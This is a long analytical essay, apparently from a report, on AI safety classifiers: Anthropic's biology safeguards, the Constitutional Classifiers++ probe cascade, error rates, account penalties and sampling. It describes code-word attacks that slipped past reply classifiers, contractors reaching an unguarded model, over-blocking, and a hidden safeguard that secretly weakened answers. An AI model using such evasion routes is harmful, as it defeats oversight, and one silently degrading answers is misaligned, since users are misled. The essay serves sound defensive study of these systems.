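The cost rule helps explain why Anthropic kept nearly all biology questions away from Fable 5 when it released the model on June 9, 2026. Anthropic later said that in its tests Fable 5 could have given a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. It also said that misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic. When C_FN is that large, a service should flag every request its classifier can't confidently clear, which will be most requests if the classifier's rules are very broad.

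On August 7, Anthropic announced rewritten rules and a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now stay with Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The change was overdue for many users. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke.

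Anthropic's post gives no false negative rate for either version, only the company's statement that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. An 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 20 of them on dangerous requests, and the new one causes 150, those 150 might include all 20 dangerous requests or only ten. In both cases fallbacks fall by 85% and users are happier, but in the second the new classifier misses half of the dangerous requests the old one caught. If releasing a dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, a single dangerous request among the 850 released would outweigh the benefit of releasing the other 849.

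It is also unclear from the figure how Anthropic achieved the drop. Raising the threshold of an unchanged classifier reduces false flags but also lets more dangerous requests through. A classifier that better separates harmless requests from dangerous ones can reduce false flags without missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new version distinguishes subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions, which would be the better kind of improvement, but its post includes no measurements to confirm this.

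Anthropic has also used the 85% figure for two quantities. In August it was the drop in all biology fallbacks, and in September it was the drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two drops can be equal only if research questions, which the classifier is still meant to flag, made up almost none of the original fallbacks. If they made up 10% and the classifier still flagged them all, flags on the harmless questions must have fallen by about 94%.

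Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with the same biology safeguards, though it was more capable. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again describes strong biology safeguards on the general model. Anthropic decided that the new model also fell short of the higher risk level. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test result would have changed the decision. Without a stated cutoff, outsiders can't tell when the potential harm from a miss has grown enough to call for a stricter threshold.

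### A cascade in production

Anthropic has published much more about a system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 using rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 successor to the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes how researchers arrived at a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one.

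The researchers began with two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. Attackers got past these by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked harmless on its own. They then replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the reply together with the prompt. The new classifier was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation.

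The next version put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, and the small one uses *a* and escalates a share *e* of traffic, the average compute per exchange is *a* + *e*. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic, which gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that, so to save much more the researchers needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

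A linear probe is a classifier that uses values the guarded model already computes. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input and output, a language model produces activations, which are long lists of internal values. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The paper estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

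The probe is hard to train because it has to score a reply before it is finished, while the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons, and ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the shared opening hardly counted. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. Both changes made the probe better at catching attacks.

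In the final system, each exchange goes through these steps:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply.
2. If the score passes a first threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
4. If the combined score passes a second threshold, the system blocks the reply.

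The scores in the third step are logits, the logarithms of the odds. Suppose the probe puts the odds of harm at 9 to 1 in favour and the classifier puts them at 99 to 1 against. The logits are about 2.2 and −4.6, and their weighted sum is −0.86, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 30%. This is below 50%, but well above the 1% the classifier gives on its own.

The researchers ran this system on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means a system scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final flag rate was 0.05%. At those rates, a service with 10 million requests a day would run 550,000 second checks and refuse 5,000 requests. About 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges would go through.

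| System | Computation (original pair = 100) | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier and one eighth of that of the earlier cascade. The eightfold saving matches the formula, in which computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 when *a* is close to zero and *e* is 5.5%. Better engineering also helped, as a newer, more efficient large classifier by itself cut computation threefold in the earlier cascade. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 classifiers added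 23.7%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from the 0.38% that the 2025 paper reported to 0.05%. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of live requests, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it, although the measurements come from different periods and models. Its advantages are that it needs little computation and that red-teamers found it the hardest of the four to break. Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are almost equal when nearly all traffic is harmless.

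### Calibrating the stages

The researchers set most of their thresholds by capping the refusal rate. For the first two designs, they chose the score at which the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and then measured how well each design resisted attack. Holding the refusal rate fixed makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by refusing more. The researchers don't say whether they tuned the final system the same way.

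A 0.1% cap set on one collection didn't carry over exactly to live traffic, where refusal rates were 0.073% for the original pair and 0.038% for the exchange classifier. Both rates were below the cap, but a developer with a strict limit on false flags would need to check the threshold again after launch.

In the two-model cascade, the researchers limited refusals by setting the large classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and limited misses by setting the small one to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. Weighing the errors by how bad they are supports this split, because an unnecessary escalation uses a little computation and causes no refusal. If a second check is a hundredth as bad as a false refusal, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.001%, a hundredth of the threshold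 for refusing.

The first threshold has to be low because the second stage can catch only what the first escalates. If the first stage escalates 90 of 100 dangerous requests, a second stage that catches 95% of what it receives will stop about 86. The probe keeps scoring as the reply grows, so it can still escalate a request it missed earlier, but not after the reply ends. The researchers also found that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks.

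Developers also choose what the first stage looks for. The paper contrasts its probe, which looks for attempts to get harmful content, with OpenAI's GPT-5 system, whose first stage checked only whether a conversation was about biology. Checking the topic is simpler, but it will escalate many harmless conversations, and a biology request disguised as another topic may never reach the second stage.

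### Why different errors help

Adding a second classifier is worthwhile only if it makes different mistakes. Take two classifiers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If they err on exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing. If their errors are independent, the result depends on how the service combines them:

| Rule for flagging | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
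|---|---|---|
| Either classifier alone | 10% | 1% |
| Both must flag | 19% | 0.01% |
| One flag is enough | 1% | 1.99% |

Requiring both classifiers to flag a request nearly doubles the misses but cuts false flags a hundredfold, so the developer can lower both thresholds to catch more and still have fewer false flags than with one classifier. A weighted score is more flexible than either rule, because strong evidence from one classifier can make up for weak evidence from the other. If the random errors in the two scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the error in the average score has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. This is half the variance of a single classifier's error when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and equal to it when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

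The researchers found this pattern in about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with Haiku stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two language models helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based on its score alone.

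The two stages may not be independent on every attack, even though their correlation on known attacks is low. The probe scores activations and the Haiku classifier scores text, but both were trained on data based on the same constitution. If the constitution omits a dangerous technique, both stages could miss it, and reweighting their scores would not help.

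## What happens to a request placed in the wrong tier

Some requests end up in the wrong tier however well a developer combines classifiers. The harm depends more on the tier's rule than on the mistake itself. A chemistry student whose request is wrongly flagged may get a slightly weaker answer, no answer, or a mark against their account, depending on the rule. In court, a wrong risk score can lead to someone being detained.

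### One flag under two rules

The handling of flagged prompts mattered in independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to Opus 4.8, which answered it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that the same flag produced a refusal through the API unless the customer had turned on an optional fallback. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with the fallback on and scored the results twice, once counting Opus's answers and once counting every refusal as a failure.

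| Test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The classifiers made the same decisions in both columns. On GPQA Diamond, the gap of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that were flagged and that Opus then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the test. A customer with the fallback on would hardly have noticed the flags, but without it the model would have failed almost half of a science exam. The overall index fell by only 0.22 points because few of its tasks set off the classifiers, and an average over all users can hide damage to a few of them in the same way.

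A flag on a harmless exam question was not necessarily a false positive by Anthropic's definition, because its rules at the time covered almost all of biology. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Fallback lowers performance more on long tasks. Agents' Last Exam tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but only 17.6% of those on which its safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder for GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% when the diverted tasks were included. Most of Fable 5's five-point gap therefore probably came from the switch.

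Including the diverted tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5. The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If those tasks had all scored 17.6%, the combined score would have been about 21%. A score of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, so the 35% and 15% figures probably count different things.

How often users encounter the fallback also depends on the kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded it on about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, and on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of real-world work. Anthropic reported it in under 5% of sessions. These figures can all be right because each covers a different mix of work. Fable 5 came first on the index even with Opus answering the flagged tasks.

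These results describe the safeguards at launch, before Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The earlier 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that the fallback rate halved.

A false flag can also cost money. The Decoder noted at the launch of Fable 5 that rerouted requests still counted towards the bill.

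### Many calls in one job

A person who asks one question runs the risk of a false flag once. An agent runs it each time it calls the model, which may be after every file it opens or command it runs. If each call has a false positive rate *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the false positive rate is 0.1% per call, a session of 50 calls has about a 5% chance of a false flag, and a run of 500 calls has about a 39% chance. To keep the risk for the longer run to 5%, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. A classifier that works well enough for chat can therefore be too error-prone for agents, even if it's equally accurate per call on both.

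What the service does after a flag matters just as much. If it uses the weaker model only for the wrongly flagged call, that model handles 0.1% of an agent's calls. If it stays on the weaker model for the rest of the run, as the Claude app does for the rest of a conversation, the weaker model handles about 21% of calls on average across many 500-call runs, more than 200 times as many. If a flag stops the job, 39% of those runs fail.

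Still, one reason to keep the fallback in place is that the flagged text stays in the conversation and may set off the classifier again. A developer could limit the time spent on the weaker model by removing the flagged text from the stronger model's input and switching back at the next separate subtask.

The calculation so far assumes that errors are independent, but reports from programmers suggest that they cluster. In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan (2026) collected complaints that words such as "token", "secrets", "sync" and "scan" kept triggering the cybersecurity classifier in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whatever the programmer was doing. These words are common in some projects and rare in others. An agent working on a login system will find "token" in many files, and each call is likely to include text from earlier calls.

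Clustering changes who gets the false flags, even when their total stays the same. Take 1,000 agent runs of 500 calls each, with an average false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Pattern of errors | False flags in total | Runs with at least one | False flags per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% on every call | 500 | about 394 | 1.3 |
| All in 20 runs, at 5% per call | 500 | 20 | 25 |

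In the second case, 98% of the runs finish without trouble, so the service looks better than the formula predicts. The other 20 runs are nearly impossible to finish on the strongest model. Retrying works for an independent error, because the next attempt will almost certainly pass, but it does little when the error is caused by a word the project has to use.

A developer can tell the two patterns apart by counting false flags per project or account as well as per call. If a few projects produce most of the false flags, examples from those projects are the most useful to add to the training data.

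### Penalties that add up

Clustered errors do the most harm when a service keeps count of flags, as OpenAI does for its API. If an organisation's requests keep reaching the high thresholds, it first gets an error and an emailed warning. If this continues past a set time, usually a week, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

The organisation may be a company whose app has thousands of users, and their false flags are all counted together. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, an app that sends 100,000 of them a day collects about 50 false flags a day, or 350 a week. If the limit were a fixed number of flags, a large honest company could reach it before a small dishonest one. OpenAI's guide doesn't say how many flags are too many or whether the limit rises with traffic.

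OpenAI's remedy is the "safety identifier", a code that the company attaches to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one user instead of all the company's users. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the reply while it runs more checks. If it has high confidence in a violation, it blocks the identifier completely. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block on one user is harder to reverse than a penalty on the whole company.

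Codex applied penalties to individual accounts. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out in early 2026, classifiers sent traffic that looked like high-risk hacking to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned in *Cyber Safety* that legitimate developers might have requests rerouted, and said owners of affected accounts could regain access by joining its verified-access programme. It expected the measure to affect a very small portion of traffic. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* lists cases that users reported as mistakes, including routine user-interface work and an entry for a machine-learning competition.

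OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. Under the rules it published for GPT-5.6, repeated flags still led to account-wide checks, but the penalty was milder than before. The checks applied only to the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, and their main effect was a delay. Users who didn't want to wait could retry on Luna, which was faster but less capable. OpenAI planned to share the checks between Codex and ChatGPT, so flags from a programming job could slow down the same person's chats.

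A limit on flags turns small differences in honest users' false-flag rates into very large differences in their chances of being penalised. For example, a service might penalise an account after three flags, and two honest people might each send it 100 requests. One is a security engineer, whose requests each have a 2% chance of being falsely flagged. The other plans holidays, and each of their requests has a 0.05% chance.

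| Flags needed for a penalty | Engineer (2% per request) | Holiday planner (0.05% per request) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 5% | less than 0.000001% |

The engineer's flag rate is 40 times the planner's, but with a three-flag limit the engineer is about 16,000 times as likely to get a penalty. This is because, when flags are rare, the chance of collecting three rises roughly with the cube of the rate. A higher limit lowers the engineer's chance of a penalty but makes it an even larger multiple of the planner's.

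An average rate hides this almost completely. If 1% of a service's honest users are like the engineer and the rest are like the planner, the average false positive rate is about 0.07%. A developer who applied that rate to everyone would expect the three-flag limit to penalise about five honest users in 100,000. It would actually penalise about 325, more than 99% of them like the engineer.

How long flags stay on the record also matters. If the holiday planner sends 100 requests a week and the count resets every Monday, the chance of a penalty within a year is about 0.1%. If flags never expire, it is about 48%, because 5,200 requests produce between two and three false flags on average. With a permanent record and a fixed limit, almost every active user would eventually get a penalty. OpenAI limits this problem by making its extra checks temporary.

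The harshest penalty is losing the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The bans were for violations of any of its terms, including the rules on which countries it serves, so most may have been unrelated to risk tiers. But if 1% of all the bans were mistakes, 14,500 accounts would have been wrongly banned in those six months.

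### Dangerous requests that skip the later checks

Over-enforcement accumulates on a user's record, while under-enforcement adds nothing to it because the later safeguards never receive the request. Suppose a service has three safeguards that each stop 90% of the dangerous requests they examine, and that their errors are independent. If all three examine every request, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through. If the second and third examine only what the first has flagged, at least 100 in 1,000 get through, because the first misses 100 and no other safeguard examines them.

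A later check that ignores the tier can recover much of the loss. If a service ran the second safeguard on a random 5% of unflagged traffic, it would find four or five of those 100 requests. That is a poor way to block them, but the developer would learn that the first safeguard was missing some requests.

A request can also reach a model without passing through any classifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed such a gap on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the company's models to produce training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of that traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They produced around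 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual use and no clearly concerning misuse.

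Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company reasons that serious help with a bioweapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. That is plausible, and the review is somewhat reassuring. But the review depended on another classifier, Sonnet 5, and if it misclassified a dangerous conversation as harmless, nobody had a reason to read that conversation.

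Anthropic wrote that the discovery made similar unknown problems in its other safeguards more likely. It also corrected its February risk report, which had overlooked these platforms, and changed its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". A second failure on the same platforms shows that the concern was reasonable. A few contractors used a flaw to get an API key, which for about two weeks gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

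Measuring the classifier alone would not have revealed the main gap. If a classifier checks 90% of the dangerous requests sent to a service and catches 95% of those it checks, it catches 85.5% overall. If all attackers use the unprotected route, the classifier catches none of their requests but still scores 95% in testing.

Counting flags by route could have revealed the problem much sooner. Anthropic's later weapons classifiers for Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of live traffic. At a similar rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags, but the contractor platforms recorded none. A developer can also send a known dangerous test request through every route each day and raise an alarm if any route fails to flag it.

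### What the user gets to know

Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it could search its stored transcripts for harm. Users can't run such a search, so whether they can spot an error depends on what the service shows them.

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models. The Decoder reported that the app didn't announce the switch, and that users learned of it only if they asked which model was answering. A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model, as did questions about ChatGPT's own persona. Some users called the practice patronising.

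Nick Turley of OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. In the statement Willison reproduced, Turley also compared the switch to the way ChatGPT already sent hard questions to reasoning models. The comparison is only partly convincing, because someone whose maths problem goes to a reasoning model gets more of what they wanted, while the people who complained had got a more restricted conversation than the one they chose.

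Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard for requests about developing the most advanced language models. It kept answering these requests, but interventions described in the system card as "not visible to the user" limited how useful it was, Fortune (2026) reported. Users did see a notice when Opus took over requests about biology and hacking. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 requests a day on a service that receives 10 million.

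Researchers objected to the secrecy more than to the limit. *Behold Mythos!*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball: "Degrading performance on ML research *without telling the user* is shockingly hostile." A researcher who gets a refusal can switch to another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days on a bad idea or publish a model comparison whose results reflect the safeguard rather than the models' actual abilities.

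Anthropic at first defended the measure as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. That argument supports restricting the help but doesn't explain why Anthropic had to hide the restriction. The strongest argument for secrecy is that a notice shows rule-breakers which wording to change. But Anthropic already accepted that risk for biological weapons, where failing to catch a dangerous request could do far more harm.

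By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, according to the announcement in WinBuzzer (2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credited the company with acting quickly but said it had not fully restored trust.

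A notice also has to be where people will see it. In June, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so the testers of Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. When OpenAI began rerouting Codex requests, the API logs showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a message. Software that runs unattended needs a distinct error code or a field in the reply. Without one, it may treat a refusal as an ordinary failure and resend the request, adding to the flags on the account.

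Knowing about a mistake doesn't help users much if they can't get it corrected. OpenAI invites people to report a wrong check with the thumbs-down button, but says this doesn't immediately remove the checks on the account. Users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can send its support staff the exact message, the time and the request ID. These reports may improve the classifier for everyone later but leave the person who made them waiting for a correction.

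People who get a formal warning can appeal through a link in the email or an online form. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a user who had been doing ordinary web-page work complained of getting no details about the supposed offence. Someone replied that the editor the user had built might have resembled misuse, but that only a manual review could confirm the cause. The user believed an AI had handled the review and "just said 'No'".

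Another post, *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, comes from a team that lost its account on June 21, 2026. The team says it was scanning its own app for weaknesses, and that OpenAI rejected its appeal and called the decision final. Both posts give only one side, and a real attacker could have written either. But when a rejection gives no reasons, no one outside OpenAI can tell an honest team from a dishonest one, and an honest team can't learn what to change.

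To correct an error on appeal, a reviewer needs evidence that the classifier didn't have, such as proof that the team owns the app. A reviewer who reads the same text under the same rules will probably make the same mistake. Suspending the penalty during the appeal would spare honest users a long wait but give attackers more time, so it makes most sense for penalties based on a few doubtful flags.

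Appeals can also mislead a developer about the classifier's accuracy. Users who never saw a notice don't appeal, and many who did see one will rephrase the question or go elsewhere. People who got dangerous help by mistake have reason not to report it. A service could halve its appeals by hiding its notices or letting more attacks through, without making the classifier more accurate.

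## Estimating the error rates from samples

Appeals are a poor guide to accuracy, so a developer who wants to know how often a classifier is wrong has to label a sample of requests and count the errors. A few hundred labels can be enough to estimate the false positive rate, but estimating the false negative rate may take millions.

### What the flag rate reveals

A service can read its flag rate straight from its logs. It depends on the base rate and both error rates:

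flag rate = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

In the running example, this is 0.001% × 95% + 99.999% × 0.05%, or about 0.051%. Almost all of it comes from the second term.

Neither term can be negative, so the false positive rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by (1 − base rate). When dangerous requests are this rare, that limit is almost equal to the flag rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 0.05% flag rate, so its system flagged at most about one in 2,000 harmless requests. This limit applies only to the average rate across the traffic the researchers measured, so some groups of users may have had a much higher rate.

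A low flag rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests a classifier misses. If the classifier in the example broke and missed all 100 dangerous requests, the day's flags would fall from about 5,095 to about 5,000. A count of that size typically varies by about 70 by chance, so the drop would not stand out.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers then confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate didn't use the model's notes or scores. A developer should therefore measure what the service finally does with a request as well as what the classifier outputs.

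False positives are easy to count because they are all among the flags. Suppose reviewers label a random 500 of the day's 5,095 flags and find nine dangerous requests. The 95% confidence interval for precision is then 0.8% to 3.4%. Such an interval is calculated so that it contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. This one is wide for precision, but it puts the number of false flags between about 4,920 and 5,050, and the false positive rate between 0.049% and 0.051%. At two minutes a label, labeling the sample takes about 17 hours.

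### An outside test of Fable 5

Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, but they can send harmless questions of their own. In June 2026 a pseudonymous author, whose site uses the handle seconds0, did this for *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The author took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8, the control, answered them all.

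| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 82–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–18% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–6.4% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 36% | 27–45% |

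These intervals are exact, calculated from the probability of every possible count. The usual bell-curve approximation would give an interval of zero width for 0 of 45. Where Fable 5 blocked all of the questions or none, the table gives a one-sided 95% bound. All the intervals assume the questions were drawn at random from their subject, but the author took the first 15.

None of the 45 test questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, a result the author calls "clean". But if the safeguards blocked 6% of such questions, a test of that size would still have about a one in 16 chance of finding no blocks. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the difference between 0% and 6% is 600,000 requests a day.

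The author also stresses that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject, but the sample is too small to establish this. Fable 5 answered four of the 30 questions in the two subjects, all in virology. If the safeguards treated both subjects alike, all four answers would fall in the same subject about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.10). With 30 questions per subject and the same proportions, *p* would have been about 0.005. The difference between biology and mathematics is clear even in this small sample.

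The headline figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Suppose 2% of a service's requests resemble the biology, chemistry and medicine questions, of which Fable 5 blocked 32 of 45, and the other 98% resemble the mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, of which it blocked none. The best estimate of the overall block rate is then 1.4%, all of it from the first group. But the second group could add as much as 6.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be nearly 8%. Narrowing that range would require many more questions like those in the second group.

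Many of the 43 blocks were also correct under Anthropic's broad launch rules, which have since changed. According to Anthropic, the retrained classifier reached its own apps and platform on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a while, different classifiers could therefore screen the same question, depending on where a customer sent it. Anthropic now lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but it gives no figures. The author kept the questions and the code, so the test would be easy to rerun.

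### Why misses take millions of labels

Misses are in the unflagged traffic, which in the running example is about 10 million requests with five dangerous ones among them. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 of these requests at random and find nothing dangerous. If a share *p* of the traffic is dangerous, the chance of finding nothing in *n* labels is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A clean sample of *n* labels therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the share of dangerous requests. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators use it to bound the rate of side effects that didn't appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends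 a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

With 10,000 clean labels, the bound is 0.03%, or 3,000 misses among 10 million requests. The last column of this table assumes the classifier caught 95 dangerous requests the same day.

| Labels, all clean | Misses that could remain | Lowest share caught that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 24% |
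| 1,000,000 | 30 | 76% |
| 3,000,000 | 10 | 90% |

If the developer labels 10,000 requests and finds no misses, it still can't rule out that the classifier misses 97% of dangerous requests. Lowering the upper bound on misses to 10 takes about 3 million labels with no misses among them, or 100,000 hours of work at two minutes each. An exact calculation, which allows for the sample being a large part of the day's traffic, gives about 2.6 million labels. A sample that large would probably contain one or two of the five real misses, and the bound would then be higher than 10.

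Spreading the labeling over several weeks doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the bound on the error rate depends only on how many labels there are. The estimate also becomes an average over a period in which the classifier and the attackers may both have changed.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. If reviewers label 10,000 requests and find no dangerous ones that the service missed, it would be wrong to report that the service misses 3,000 a day. In drug safety, the same mistake can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is.

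Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence have argued for years about this problem in measuring recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors who imply that a sample of 385 or 2,400 documents measures recall precisely. Those sizes give margins of error of 5 and 2 percentage points for a share estimated from the whole sample, but recall can be estimated only from the relevant documents in it. If 1% of documents are relevant, a sample of 2,400 contains about 24 of them, and the margin for a recall of 80% is about 16 points.

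*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant and so suggest perfect recall. This gives people who evaluate their own search system a reason to sample less, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss. A developer who can report "no misses found" without the number of labels has the same incentive. Reporting the upper bound on the miss rate removes that incentive, because using fewer labels raises the bound.

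The rule of three also assumes that the labels are independent. If reviewers label ten requests from each of 1,000 accounts, and requests from the same account are nearly all alike, the 10,000 labels give little more information than 1,000 independent ones would, and the bound rises towards 30,000 misses. Sampling one request per account avoids most of this problem, though the developer then has to weight each label by how much traffic the account sends. When the data come in groups, the developer can calculate the interval by resampling whole groups, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does with scientific papers and their reviews.

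### Sampling by score

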